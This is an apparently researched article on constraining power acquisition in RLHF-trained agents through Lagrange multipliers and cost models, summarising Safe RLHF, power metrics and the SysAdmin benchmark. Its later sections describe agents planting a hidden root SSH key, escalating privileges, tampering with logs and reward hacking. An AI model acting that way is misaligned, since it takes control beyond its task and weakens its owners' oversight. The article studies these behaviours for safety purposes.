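# Lagrangian cost constraints against power acquisition in constrained RLHF

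## Constrained RLHF and the meaning of power acquisition

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Constrained RLHF trains the model to score as well as it can on one learned measure, usually helpfulness, while keeping the average of a second learned measure, usually harm, under a set level. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this idea to language models, using a Lagrange multiplier to limit harmful text. The multiplier is a number that sets how heavily harm counts against the model, and it changes during training. The same method could in principle limit power acquisition, where an AI agent takes access, resources or influence that its task does not call for. Whether it would work there is less clear, and depends on details of both the training method and the behaviour.

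### RLHF in three steps

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, was trained with the standard RLHF recipe. First, people write example answers, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Next, people compare several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model R, learns to predict which output they prefer. The probability that people prefer output A to output B is usually modelled as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives 88%. Finally, the model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy,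 which is a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

A policy optimized against a reward model without constraint will eventually produce bad outputs that score well. RLHF therefore usually penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the objective as average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, even when moving further away would increase reward.

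InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the last step. PPO divides an output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated it. It does not count any gain from pushing this ratio outside a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2, so that no single update changes the policy much.

In standard RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one response, and Dai and colleagues likewise worked with single-turn conversations. An agent that runs commands on a computer takes many actions per episode, and it may acquire some access early and use it only much later. The RLHF recipe has also changed. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and notes that many teams turn off the KL penalty when they train reasoning models. A safety argument that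 relies on the KL penalty may not apply to agents trained this way.

### A limit on average cost, and its price

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. The agent is in some state and chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads, with certain probabilities, to a next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the steps and a budget b for the average total. The problem becomes:

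maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

Here R and C are the total reward and total cost of an episode, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. Many versions also use a discount factor γ, a number below 1, to make later steps count for less. The framework started outside AI safety. Routledge, the publisher of Eitan Altman's standard book on it, describes a single controller with several aims, such as keeping delays short while maximizing throughput. In constrained RLHF, a second learned network, the cost model, supplies C.

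The example of a courier firm illustrates how the price on a constraint works. A van delivery earns the firm €10 in profit and emits 4 kg of carbon dioxide, while a bicycle delivery earns €7 and emits nothing. The city limits average emissions to 1 kg per delivery. The firm earns the most within that limit by sending a quarter of its parcels by van and the rest by bicycle, for an average profit of €7.75 per delivery.

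Now suppose the city replaces the limit with a charge for emissions. At €0.50 per kg, a van delivery nets €8, so the firm uses only vans and emits four times the old limit. At €1 per kg, a van delivery nets €6, so the firm uses only bicycles. At exactly €0.75 per kg, both net €7, so the firm loses nothing by choosing the mix that was most profitable under the limit. This charge of €0.75 per kg is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It is also what the limit costs the firm at the margin, since raising the limit from 1 kg to 1.1 kg would increase average profit by 7.5 cents, or €0.75 per extra kilogram.

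The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with the expression E[R] − λ(E[C] − b), which it maximizes over the policy and minimizes over λ ≥ 0. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that solving this max-min problem also solves the original problem, provided that at least one policy stays strictly under the budget. The courier has such a policy, since it can choose to use only bicycles.

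The right value of the multiplier λ isn't known in advance, so training has to find it. *CSPO* (2026) describes the usual rule, which adds to λ a small multiple of the average cost minus the budget and keeps λ from going below zero. PPO-Lagrangian, which *CSPO* credits to Ray and colleagues (2019), alternates this step with ordinary PPO updates of the policy.

Suppose the city starts at a price of zero and each evening adds €0.10 for every kilogram of average excess. After three days of vans, the price reaches €0.90 and the firm switches to bicycles. The price then falls to €0.70, and the firm returns to vans, then repeats a cycle of one day of vans and three of bicycles indefinitely. Emissions average exactly 1 kg per delivery over the cycle, but the firm doesn't run the right mix on any single day. A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually than this firm, so training may not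 cycle in the same way, but it can.

### Why an agent might take more power than it needs

A power cost would count only what an agent acquires beyond the needs of its task. For example, if installing software requires administrator rights, using them for the installation would not add to the cost, but keeping them afterwards would.

The general reason to expect such behaviour is called instrumental convergence, an idea that Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made prominent. Some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have a reason to pursue them. Access lets an agent do more kinds of things and retry what failed. Money buys whatever else the agent turns out to need, and influence gets people to help or keeps them from interfering. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that staying in operation and gathering information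 count as power, since both leave an agent better able to reach its goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the best total reward that an agent could collect starting from s, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do from here on if its goal were drawn at random. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that someone has shut down for good can only stay where it is, and its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose which of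 two states to settle in has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The main result is a counting argument, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a simplified Pac-Man game. The game has three possible endings: the ghost kills the player at once, the player survives and eats a cherry, or the player survives and eats an apple. There are six ways to assign any three different values, such as 10, 5 and 0, to these endings. Immediate death is the best ending in two of the six, and survival leads to the best ending in the other four, because two of the three endings require survival.

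Turner and colleagues prove their theorem only for optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller. "Most reward functions" means most reshufflings of rewards among states, so the theorem is weak evidence about the rewards that developers actually write. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the optimality requirement and showed it is enough that changing the agent's settings can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Many imperfect decision-makers meet this condition, but an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings does not.

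Philosophers have raised objections. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also challenges the counting argument. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and never leaving. So either the danger has an easy fix, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to behaviour. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with random desires lean towards some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance, but this supports only part of Bostrom's list.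 Tarsney defends a core of the idea but concedes that it often predicts little, because one frequently cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and an agent that looks after one server is very far from having that chance.

These objections apply mostly to the claim that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. The case for a limit during training needs a much weaker premise. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with the access it starts with, and 85% when it first grants itself administrator rights. If the reward model scores only success, reinforcement learning will tend to make that behavior more likely, whether or not the agent values power and whether or not most possible agents would.

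*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test in which language models administer a Linux machine, describes what power acquisition could look like. The agent's task is to make sure that SSH, the program for logging in to a server remotely, is running and accepts only cryptographic keys. The agent does this, then adds its own key to the list of keys that open the root account, which has full control of the machine. The server now works as its owner asked, but the agent can log back in as root at any time.

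The researchers give this as a warning sign to look for and do not report seeing it. They did see milder behavior, in which models enabled remote login for root, turned restricted accounts into full ones and probed for administrator rights. Across 2,800 tasks and seven models, all since superseded, an AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking and human reviewers upheld 40. Some of the flagged cases look more like confusion than strategy, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro began tasks that it could see in the queue but that nobody had yet assigned. The rate was low overall, but it rose from 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer to 8.7% on those that took 16 to 20.

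### Four views on how to impose the limit

No published study appears to have trained a language model using PPO-Lagrangian with a separate cost on power acquisition. The evidence comes from text games, simulated robots, mathematical derivations and studies of general harm in chatbots, and it bears on four views of how such a constraint should work.

One approach is to limit the average cost and let the multiplier adapt. Dai and colleagues argue that any fixed weighting of helpfulness against harm risks sacrificing one for the other, whereas an adaptive multiplier responds as the model changes. However, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these multiplier updates accumulate past cost errors, and that their interaction with policy training can cause oscillation and make results sensitive to step size.

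A fixed penalty avoids that problem because its weight stays constant during training. The developer picks the weight, subtracts that many points of reward per point of cost, and trains as usual. But the choice of weight can greatly change the result, as with the courier firm, which used only vans at €0.50 and no vans at €1.

Others doubt that limiting the average is enough. The courier's best plan meets the limit on average, yet one delivery in four emits four times the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses a chemical process with a maximum temperature to make the same point, that limiting expected cost gives a statistical guarantee but does not forbid individual violations. This could be serious for power acquisition, since an agent needs to plant a lasting key only once. One remedy is to limit conditional value at risk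 (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions this option for covering rare events. A stricter remedy is to limit the cost of every episode. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every response but switched to the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter limit.

On the remaining view, the form of the limit matters less than the cost model behind it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists reward hacking and over-optimisation among the documented failures of RLHF, and a cost model is a learned network with the same sort of gaps as a reward model. If the policy finds episodes in which the agent keeps its root key and the cost model scores them as harmless, the measured average cost falls, the multiplier falls with it, and a limit on the worst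 episodes does not apply to them.

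## How Safe RLHF enforces a cost limit

Safe RLHF limits the average score that a learned cost model gives to a chatbot's answers, so the limit depends on the labels used to train that model. In ordinary RLHF, labellers give one overall preference, so each must decide how much extra help makes up for a little extra harm. Dai and colleagues had labellers judge helpfulness and harm separately.

### Separate labels for help and harm

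Labellers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violations and self-harm. Labellers then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A single overall ranking would not show whether an answer won because it was more helpful or because it was less harmful. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness, and only the plan is labelled unsafe.

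Labellers also answered the separate questions more consistently. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when giving one overall preference. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Even so, the labellers, about 70 people who had passed a screening test out of about 200 candidates, disagreed about safety a third of the time, which limits how often any cost model can match their labels.

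### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model and the cost model both start as copies of LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, by minimising this loss:

L = −E[ln σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l))] − E[ln σ(s_w·C(y_w)) + ln σ(s_l·C(y_l))]

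Here y_w is the more harmful answer of the pair and y_l the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 if labellers marked the answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe.

The pairwise term, before the second minus sign, is the standard loss for learning from comparisons. It depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A model trained on this term alone can order answers by harm, but its zero point is arbitrary, so its scores can't support a meaningful limit on average cost.

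The classification term, which makes up the rest of the loss, sets the zero point of the cost scale. Dai and colleagues justify it by imagining a virtual response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labeling an answer unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the virtual response, which has probability σ(C(y)). Labeling it safe means judging it less harmful, which has probability σ(−C(y)). Both cases fit the expression σ(s·C(y)), where s is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, so each safety label becomes a comparison with a response that nobody has to write. If an unsafe answer scores +2, the model gives its label a probability of 88% and the answer adds 0.13 to the loss. If the same answer scores −2, the probability is 12% and it adds 2.13.

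The ICLR 2024 version of Dai and colleagues' paper includes a test of a cost model trained without the classification term. That model ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, and its scores for safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. With the term included, the figures for the same round of data were 74.47% and 95.62%, so the labels improved the ranking as well. The researchers also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, but this reduced harm much less than the full method did. In their explanation, training uses the rankings to determine which direction to move in and the labels to locate the limit.

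### From every response to the average

Once zero marks the border of harm, the natural constraint is that no answer should cross it:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

Dai and colleagues gave up this limit because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee it. They don't elaborate, but the difficulty is that a language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, while training scores only the answers it samples. PPO improves an average over those samples and cannot rule out an answer that never came up.

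The substitute puts the constraint in the same form as the objective. They define

J_R = E[R(y, x)] and J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d

and maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0. This is the constraint E[C] ≤ b with a budget b = −d. They describe d as a setting that controls the probability of harmful responses, and across three rounds of training they used budgets of 0, −3 and −3.

A budget of −3 limits the average cost, which is only loosely linked to the share of harmful answers. An answer that scores −3 has about a 5% chance of being harmful, according to the cost model. But a policy that scores −4 on nine answers in ten and +6 on the tenth also averages −3 and meets the limit. The courier firm's emissions on a delivery could not fall below zero, whereas a chatbot's score can, so very harmless answers offset harmful ones. A power cost that counts only what an agent takes beyond its task's needs would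 have a minimum of zero and prevent this offsetting, unless its developers copied Safe RLHF's signed scale.

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R(θ) + λ·J_C(θ)]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. This is the expression from the previous section with its sign reversed, since training software usually minimises. When J_C is above zero, raising λ makes the expression larger without end, and only a policy with lower cost can bring it back down. When J_C is below zero, the best λ is zero and the policy is free to pursue reward.

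### One step of training

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model and cost model each score the finished answers. Both scores apply to the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and every earlier token gets zero. Each token also carries a KL penalty. The 2023 paper subtracts this penalty from the reward and adds it to the cost, with weight β/2 in each, while the ICLR version uses the full weight β in each.

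Next, training estimates two advantages for each token, which measure how far the reward and the cost came out above what the policy could expect at that point. Each set of advantages goes into its own PPO loss, L_R for reward and L_C for cost, and the policy's parameters change by the rule

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − (η/(1 + λ(k)))·∇[L_R − λ(k)·L_C] − η·γ·∇L_PTX

where η is the learning rate. L_C has a minus sign in its definition, so subtracting it penalises cost. L_PTX is an ordinary imitation loss on Alpaca's instruction data, with weight γ, which helps the model keep the skills it already had.

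Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add to one. At λ = 1, each has a weight of one half, and at λ = 3, reward has a weight of one quarter and cost three quarters. Without the division, a rising multiplier would also make each update larger. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a code library for constrained reinforcement learning, shows the same scaling.

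The published formula appears to contain a mistake in how it clips the cost loss. It uses the same clipping rule (PPO's limit on large changes in probability) as for the reward loss, even though training pushes cost down and reward up. Taken literally, the rule does not limit updates that lower cost, and it removes the cost correction for a costly token that has already become much more probable. Implementations can avoid this by combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping, as *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) does for a coding agent.

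To update the multiplier, training needs an estimate of J_C. Any single batch is noisy, so Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of the cost model's scores. This smooths out chance differences between batches, but it also means that λ partly reflects how the policy behaved some steps ago. The update is

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α·λ(k)·J_C

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. Suppose that α = 0.1, λ = 1 and J_C = 0.5, so average cost is half a point over budget. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.05, and λ becomes about 1.05.

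The usual rule, which adds α·J_C to λ directly, would also give 1.05 here, but the two rules give different results at other values of λ. Updating ln λ keeps λ positive without an extra step. The additional factor of λ appears because the formula is gradient ascent on λ·J_C with respect to ln λ, so the change in λ is roughly proportional to λ². For the same violation, a multiplier of 4 rises to 4.89, compared with 4.05 under the additive rule, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1005, compared with 0.15. If a policy has stayed within the cost limit long enough for λ to become small, this rule therefore reacts very weakly when the policy first exceeds the limit, which is one of several reasons to examine how λ behaves over many steps. Dai and colleagues started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds and used smaller learning rates than the example, 0.01 and then 0.04.

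### The best policy at a given price

If λ stays fixed, the policy that training aims for has a simple formula. Take one prompt. The policy π should maximise the average of R − λC, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires the quantity

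R(y) − λC(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

to be the same for every answer y. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((R(y) − λC(y))/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove this for Safe RLHF's setting. The same derivation applies to whole episodes if R and C score the episode and the KL penalty covers only the agent's own choices.

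Suppose an agent can finish a task in two ways, and the first leaves it with a key to the root account. The first way scores 2 points higher on reward and 1 point higher on cost. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the exponent is (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2, so the odds of keeping the key rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, over the reference policy. At λ = 3 the exponent is −2, and the odds fall to about 0.14 of their reference value. If the reference policy kept the key once for every 100 clean episodes, the new policy would keep it about 7 times per 100 clean episodes at λ = 1 and about once per 740 at λ = 3. The odds don't change at λ = 2, where λ equals the extra reward per unit of extra cost.

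A smaller β makes the policy respond more sharply to the price. At 0.1, the value that Dai and colleagues used, the same two prices would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and by 0.00005, which is close to the courier firm's all-or-nothing response to the charge. But the exponential never reaches zero, so the best constrained policy might still do anything the reference policy might do, only less often.

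Chittepu and colleagues also show that, for these ideal policies, average cost never rises as λ rises. If some policy stays strictly under the budget and the best λ is above zero, then the best policy's average cost exactly equals the budget. For a power cost, a budget above zero therefore permits some power acquisition. When the limit binds, an ideal learner would use the whole budget, acquiring access wherever that earned the most reward.

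One test of the relationship involved sampling several answers from a fixed model and keeping the one with the highest R − λC. With models of about 3 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families, values of λ below the calculated one broke the cost limit, and values above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calculated λ for Llama was 0.6.

The formula describes the standard Lagrangian, and Safe RLHF's own update aims at something slightly different. In the ICLR version, both reward and cost carry the full KL penalty, so the division by 1 + λ cancels out for the penalty but not for the scores. Working through the algebra, and leaving the imitation loss aside, the best policy becomes

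π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((R(y) − λC(y))/((1 + λ)·β))

In the key example, the odds would then rise 2.7-fold at λ = 1 and fall only to 0.61 of their original value at λ = 3. With the half penalties of the 2023 paper, the figures are 7.4 and 0.37. The break-even λ is still 2 in every version, but only the scaled versions have a floor on the odds. As λ grows, the exponent in the ICLR version approaches −C/β, so the odds in this example can't fall below 0.14 of their original value. At β = 0.1 the floor is around 0.00005 and hardly matters. A developer who chose a large β to keep an agent close to a trusted reference policy would also raise the floor, which could make some cost limits impossible to meet.

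In practice, training does not reach these optima. The formula assumes that the policy can take any probability distribution, but a neural network can represent only some of them, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Safe RLHF also takes only a few gradient steps before the multiplier changes again, so the optimum moves before the policy reaches it.

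### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it often gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which made improvement easy to see. They then ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they gathered prompts, sampled three to six answers to each, had people label the answers, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. The reference policy in each round was the model from the round before.

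The first-round prompts came from public collections, and many were about safety. Before each later round, the researchers attacked the latest model (red-teaming) and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses, 464 in round two and 636 in round three. Some asked the model to play a bigot, others asked it to list the advantages of something harmful, and one asked for a Python program that would judge government officials by race. Harmful answers became less common despite these additions. Both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of about 31,300 labelled pairs in the first round, and in 1,973 of 33,300 in the third.

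Human labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

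The accuracy of the learned models on test data was more modest:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Throughout, the cost model misjudged which of two answers was more harmful in about a quarter of pairs. Its accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell by about ten percentage points after the first round, perhaps because the red-team prompts made the cases harder. By the end, it misclassified about one answer in seven. The Lagrange multiplier responded only to the average of the cost model's scores.

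People judged the answers, so the fall to 2.45% does not depend on that cost model. It does depend on the evaluation prompts, which the same team assembled, partly from its own red-teaming. The fall also has several causes, because each round added new prompts and labels as well as more constrained training. Two narrower comparisons give better evidence about the method. When the researchers relabelled the first-round answers with one overall preference and ran ordinary PPO, helpfulness rose clearly but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The adaptive multiplier also did better than all seven fixed weights they tried.

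Human judgement also affected the training in a way the formulas leave out. In the ICLR version, Dai and colleagues explain that continued training against the same reward and cost models can easily lead to reward hacking. They therefore used a small human evaluation and a separate set of scoring models to compare models from different points in a run, and kept one that had trained enough without over-optimising. They did this for every method they tested, so the comparisons are fair. But the final model's safety depended partly on people deciding when to stop, and those people could recognise a harmful chatbot answer by reading it.

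Chittepu and colleagues later trained a more recent 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Safe RLHF and compared it with several alternatives on 1,024 prompts. Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods tested. One set of scores came from reward and cost models released by the Safe RLHF team, so it was not fully independent. The other came from GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality.

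### Beyond single-turn chat

Dai and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Limiting conversations to one turn makes scoring much easier for the cost model, since everything it needs is available when the answer ends. It also keeps the learning problem small. An answer had at most a few hundred tokens, and one score at the end indicated whether the whole answer was harmful. An agent's episode, by contrast, might include hundreds of commands, only one of which copies a key.

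*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. The researchers found training highly unstable at first and had trouble telling whether the data, the settings or the constrained method was the cause. After adding a bound on the budget, they reported gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used constrained learning to limit physical harm from robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions.

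The extension closest to an agent with a power cost is by Rajput and Vogelstein, who trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to work from flawed specifications. In each of up to six turns, the model could question the user or submit its program. The cost was the number of questions it asked per episode, so the budget limited how much of the user's attention it used. The researchers counted questions instead of turns so that the model could not lower its cost by packing several questions into one turn. A second language model played the user and counted the questions, so the researchers did not need to learn a cost model from human labels.

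The untrained model averaged 0.86 questions per problem, and its programs passed 69.0% of the tests. With a budget of 0.5, the trained models averaged about 0.45 questions on new problems and performed about as well as the untrained model. With a budget of 0.75, two separate runs averaged 0.72 and 0.78 questions, and both passed significantly more tests than the untrained model, up to 76.1% in the better run. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, performance fell below the untrained model's. Nothing enforced the budget after training, so the 0.78 run could slightly exceed its limit. Success rates also differed noticeably between runs with the same budget. Rajput and Vogelstein attribute this partly to batches of only 32 episodes, which gave the multiplier a noisy estimate of the average number of questions, even though a large share of episodes included a question to the user.

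## Training a cost model for power acquisition

A cost model can limit only what its labels cover, and Safe RLHF's labels cover harmful answers to questions. To limit power acquisition, developers would need a new definition of harm. Their labellers would also have to review an agent's actions, because its final message may not reveal them.

### Harm categories written for answers

Safe RLHF took its labelling method from the dataset described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023), which also defines all 14 harm categories and includes the labellers' guide. None of the categories covers an agent that acquires access, resources or influence for itself. The nearest ones cover particular crimes. "Privacy violation" includes unauthorised access to personal data, and the guide lists hacking under financial and property crime. A cost model trained on these labels might therefore penalise an agent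 that steals money, but would be unlikely to penalise one that secures a server as asked and then adds its own root key.

The labels also don't cover an agent's actions. Labellers read a question and an answer, which averaged 61 words in the first release, and decided whether the pair as a whole posed a risk. An agent that has just planted an SSH key might finish with the message "SSH is running and accepts only keys", which is safe in all 14 categories. To catch this, labellers would need to see the command log. They would also need to see the task and the agent's permissions, because the same command can be the assignment in one task and a backdoor in another.

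BeaverTails suggests labelling power acquisition through narrow questions, such as whether the agent finished with access it no longer needed. In the project's early weeks, labellers judged harm in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% once labellers went through specific harm categories before ranking.

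### Total power and excess power

The oldest set of power labels for language agents comes from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. As Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues explain in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), its annotations measure four kinds of power: physical impact, money, effects on well-being and social influence. The power of a policy π is

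Power(π) = average over playthroughs of (E_physical + E_money + E_wellbeing + E_influence)

where each E adds up that kind of power over every scene in a playthrough.

This sum ignores how much power the task requires. In a game about winning a throne, it would count winning as a cost. On ten of the games, an agent trained only to score points collected 64% more power than an agent that chose at random, and scored about two and a half times as many points. The labels don't show how much of that agent's power was needed to earn those points. Adding the four kinds of power together also assumes an exchange rate between, say, money and physical force.

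Empowerment is a way to measure power without labels. It is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about later states of the world. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of four states has 2 bits of empowerment, and one that can choose among 64 has 6 bits. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a version of it from text logs:

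I(a; s* | s) = E[log (P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s))]

The current state is s, the action is a, and a later state is s*. The ratio is large when knowing the action makes the later state much easier to predict. The method encodes observations and actions as vectors and trains two scoring functions. The first matches the current observation with later observations, and the second does the same but also takes the action as input. The estimate is the average difference between their scores.

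In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on another page before it could use a shop's administration site. It logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones (true empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value reflects estimation error). The method thus identified when the agent gained control of the site, although no one had specified that logging in mattered.

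But the agent needed to log in to do its job, so a cost based on this score would penalise necessary access. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking. In most of their tests it rose with task reward, so a low-empowerment agent may just be bad at its task. The estimate can also be high when the agent controls nothing useful. On retail customer-service tasks, small models invented invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages raised their scores.

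Another problem is that the formula uses the agent's own mix of actions. If an agent always copies the root key when it gets the chance, knowing its action adds nothing to the prediction, so the ratio is 1 and that step contributes zero. Training could therefore meet a budget on this quantity by making the agent grab power every time. The classical definition avoids this by taking the maximum over all possible policies. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, note that this maximum is hard to find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that classical empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and prefers the POWER measure of Turner and colleagues.

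Heitzig and Potham measure the power of people instead. They define a person's power as log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, where V(g) is the probability that the person can bring about goal g, and an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable options. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, and an agent that blocks half of those goals removes 1 bit. Such a loss is close to what people fear from a power-seeking system. However, calculating it requires a model of the world that includes people and their possible goals, and the measure might barely change if an agent acquires a root key but doesn't use it.

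The measure that best fits a power cost is the excess over what a task needs, which is how Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking in SysAdmin. They set a minimum of resources and permissions for each task and look for anything beyond it in five dimensions:

- self-preservation, such as setting up ways to persist after the task
- increased autonomy, such as unnecessary privilege escalation
- resource acquisition, including needless data collection
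- environment modification, including reinterpreting a task to justify more access
- strategic concealment, such as tampering with logs

In practice, an AI judge reads the log and decides whether the agent took more than it needed, and nobody computes the size of the excess. The judge is as uncertain as the agent was about what the task required.

### How often agents exceed the minimum

Azarm and colleagues gave each of seven models ten Linux administration tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. They repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. The models received either a threat of termination if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both messages, or neither. The termination threat did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged it in 2.00% of tasks with neither message,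 1.00% with the threat alone, 2.14% with the warning alone and 2.14% with both.

Human reviewers rejected 11 of the judge's 51 flags. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated rates of 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.54% for GPT-5.2, 1.03% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.78% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, 0.28% for GPT-5 mini, and zero for Grok 4 Fast. Because these models are old, the figures are mainly useful for showing what power labels look like.

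Much of the flagged behaviour is confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for nearly half the flags, and Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its behaviour to hallucination. In one case it repaired a data pipeline as asked, then invented a log-analysis task and wrote a report, which the judge counted as environment modification. A cost model trained on such labels would learn much more about straying from the task than about acquiring control.

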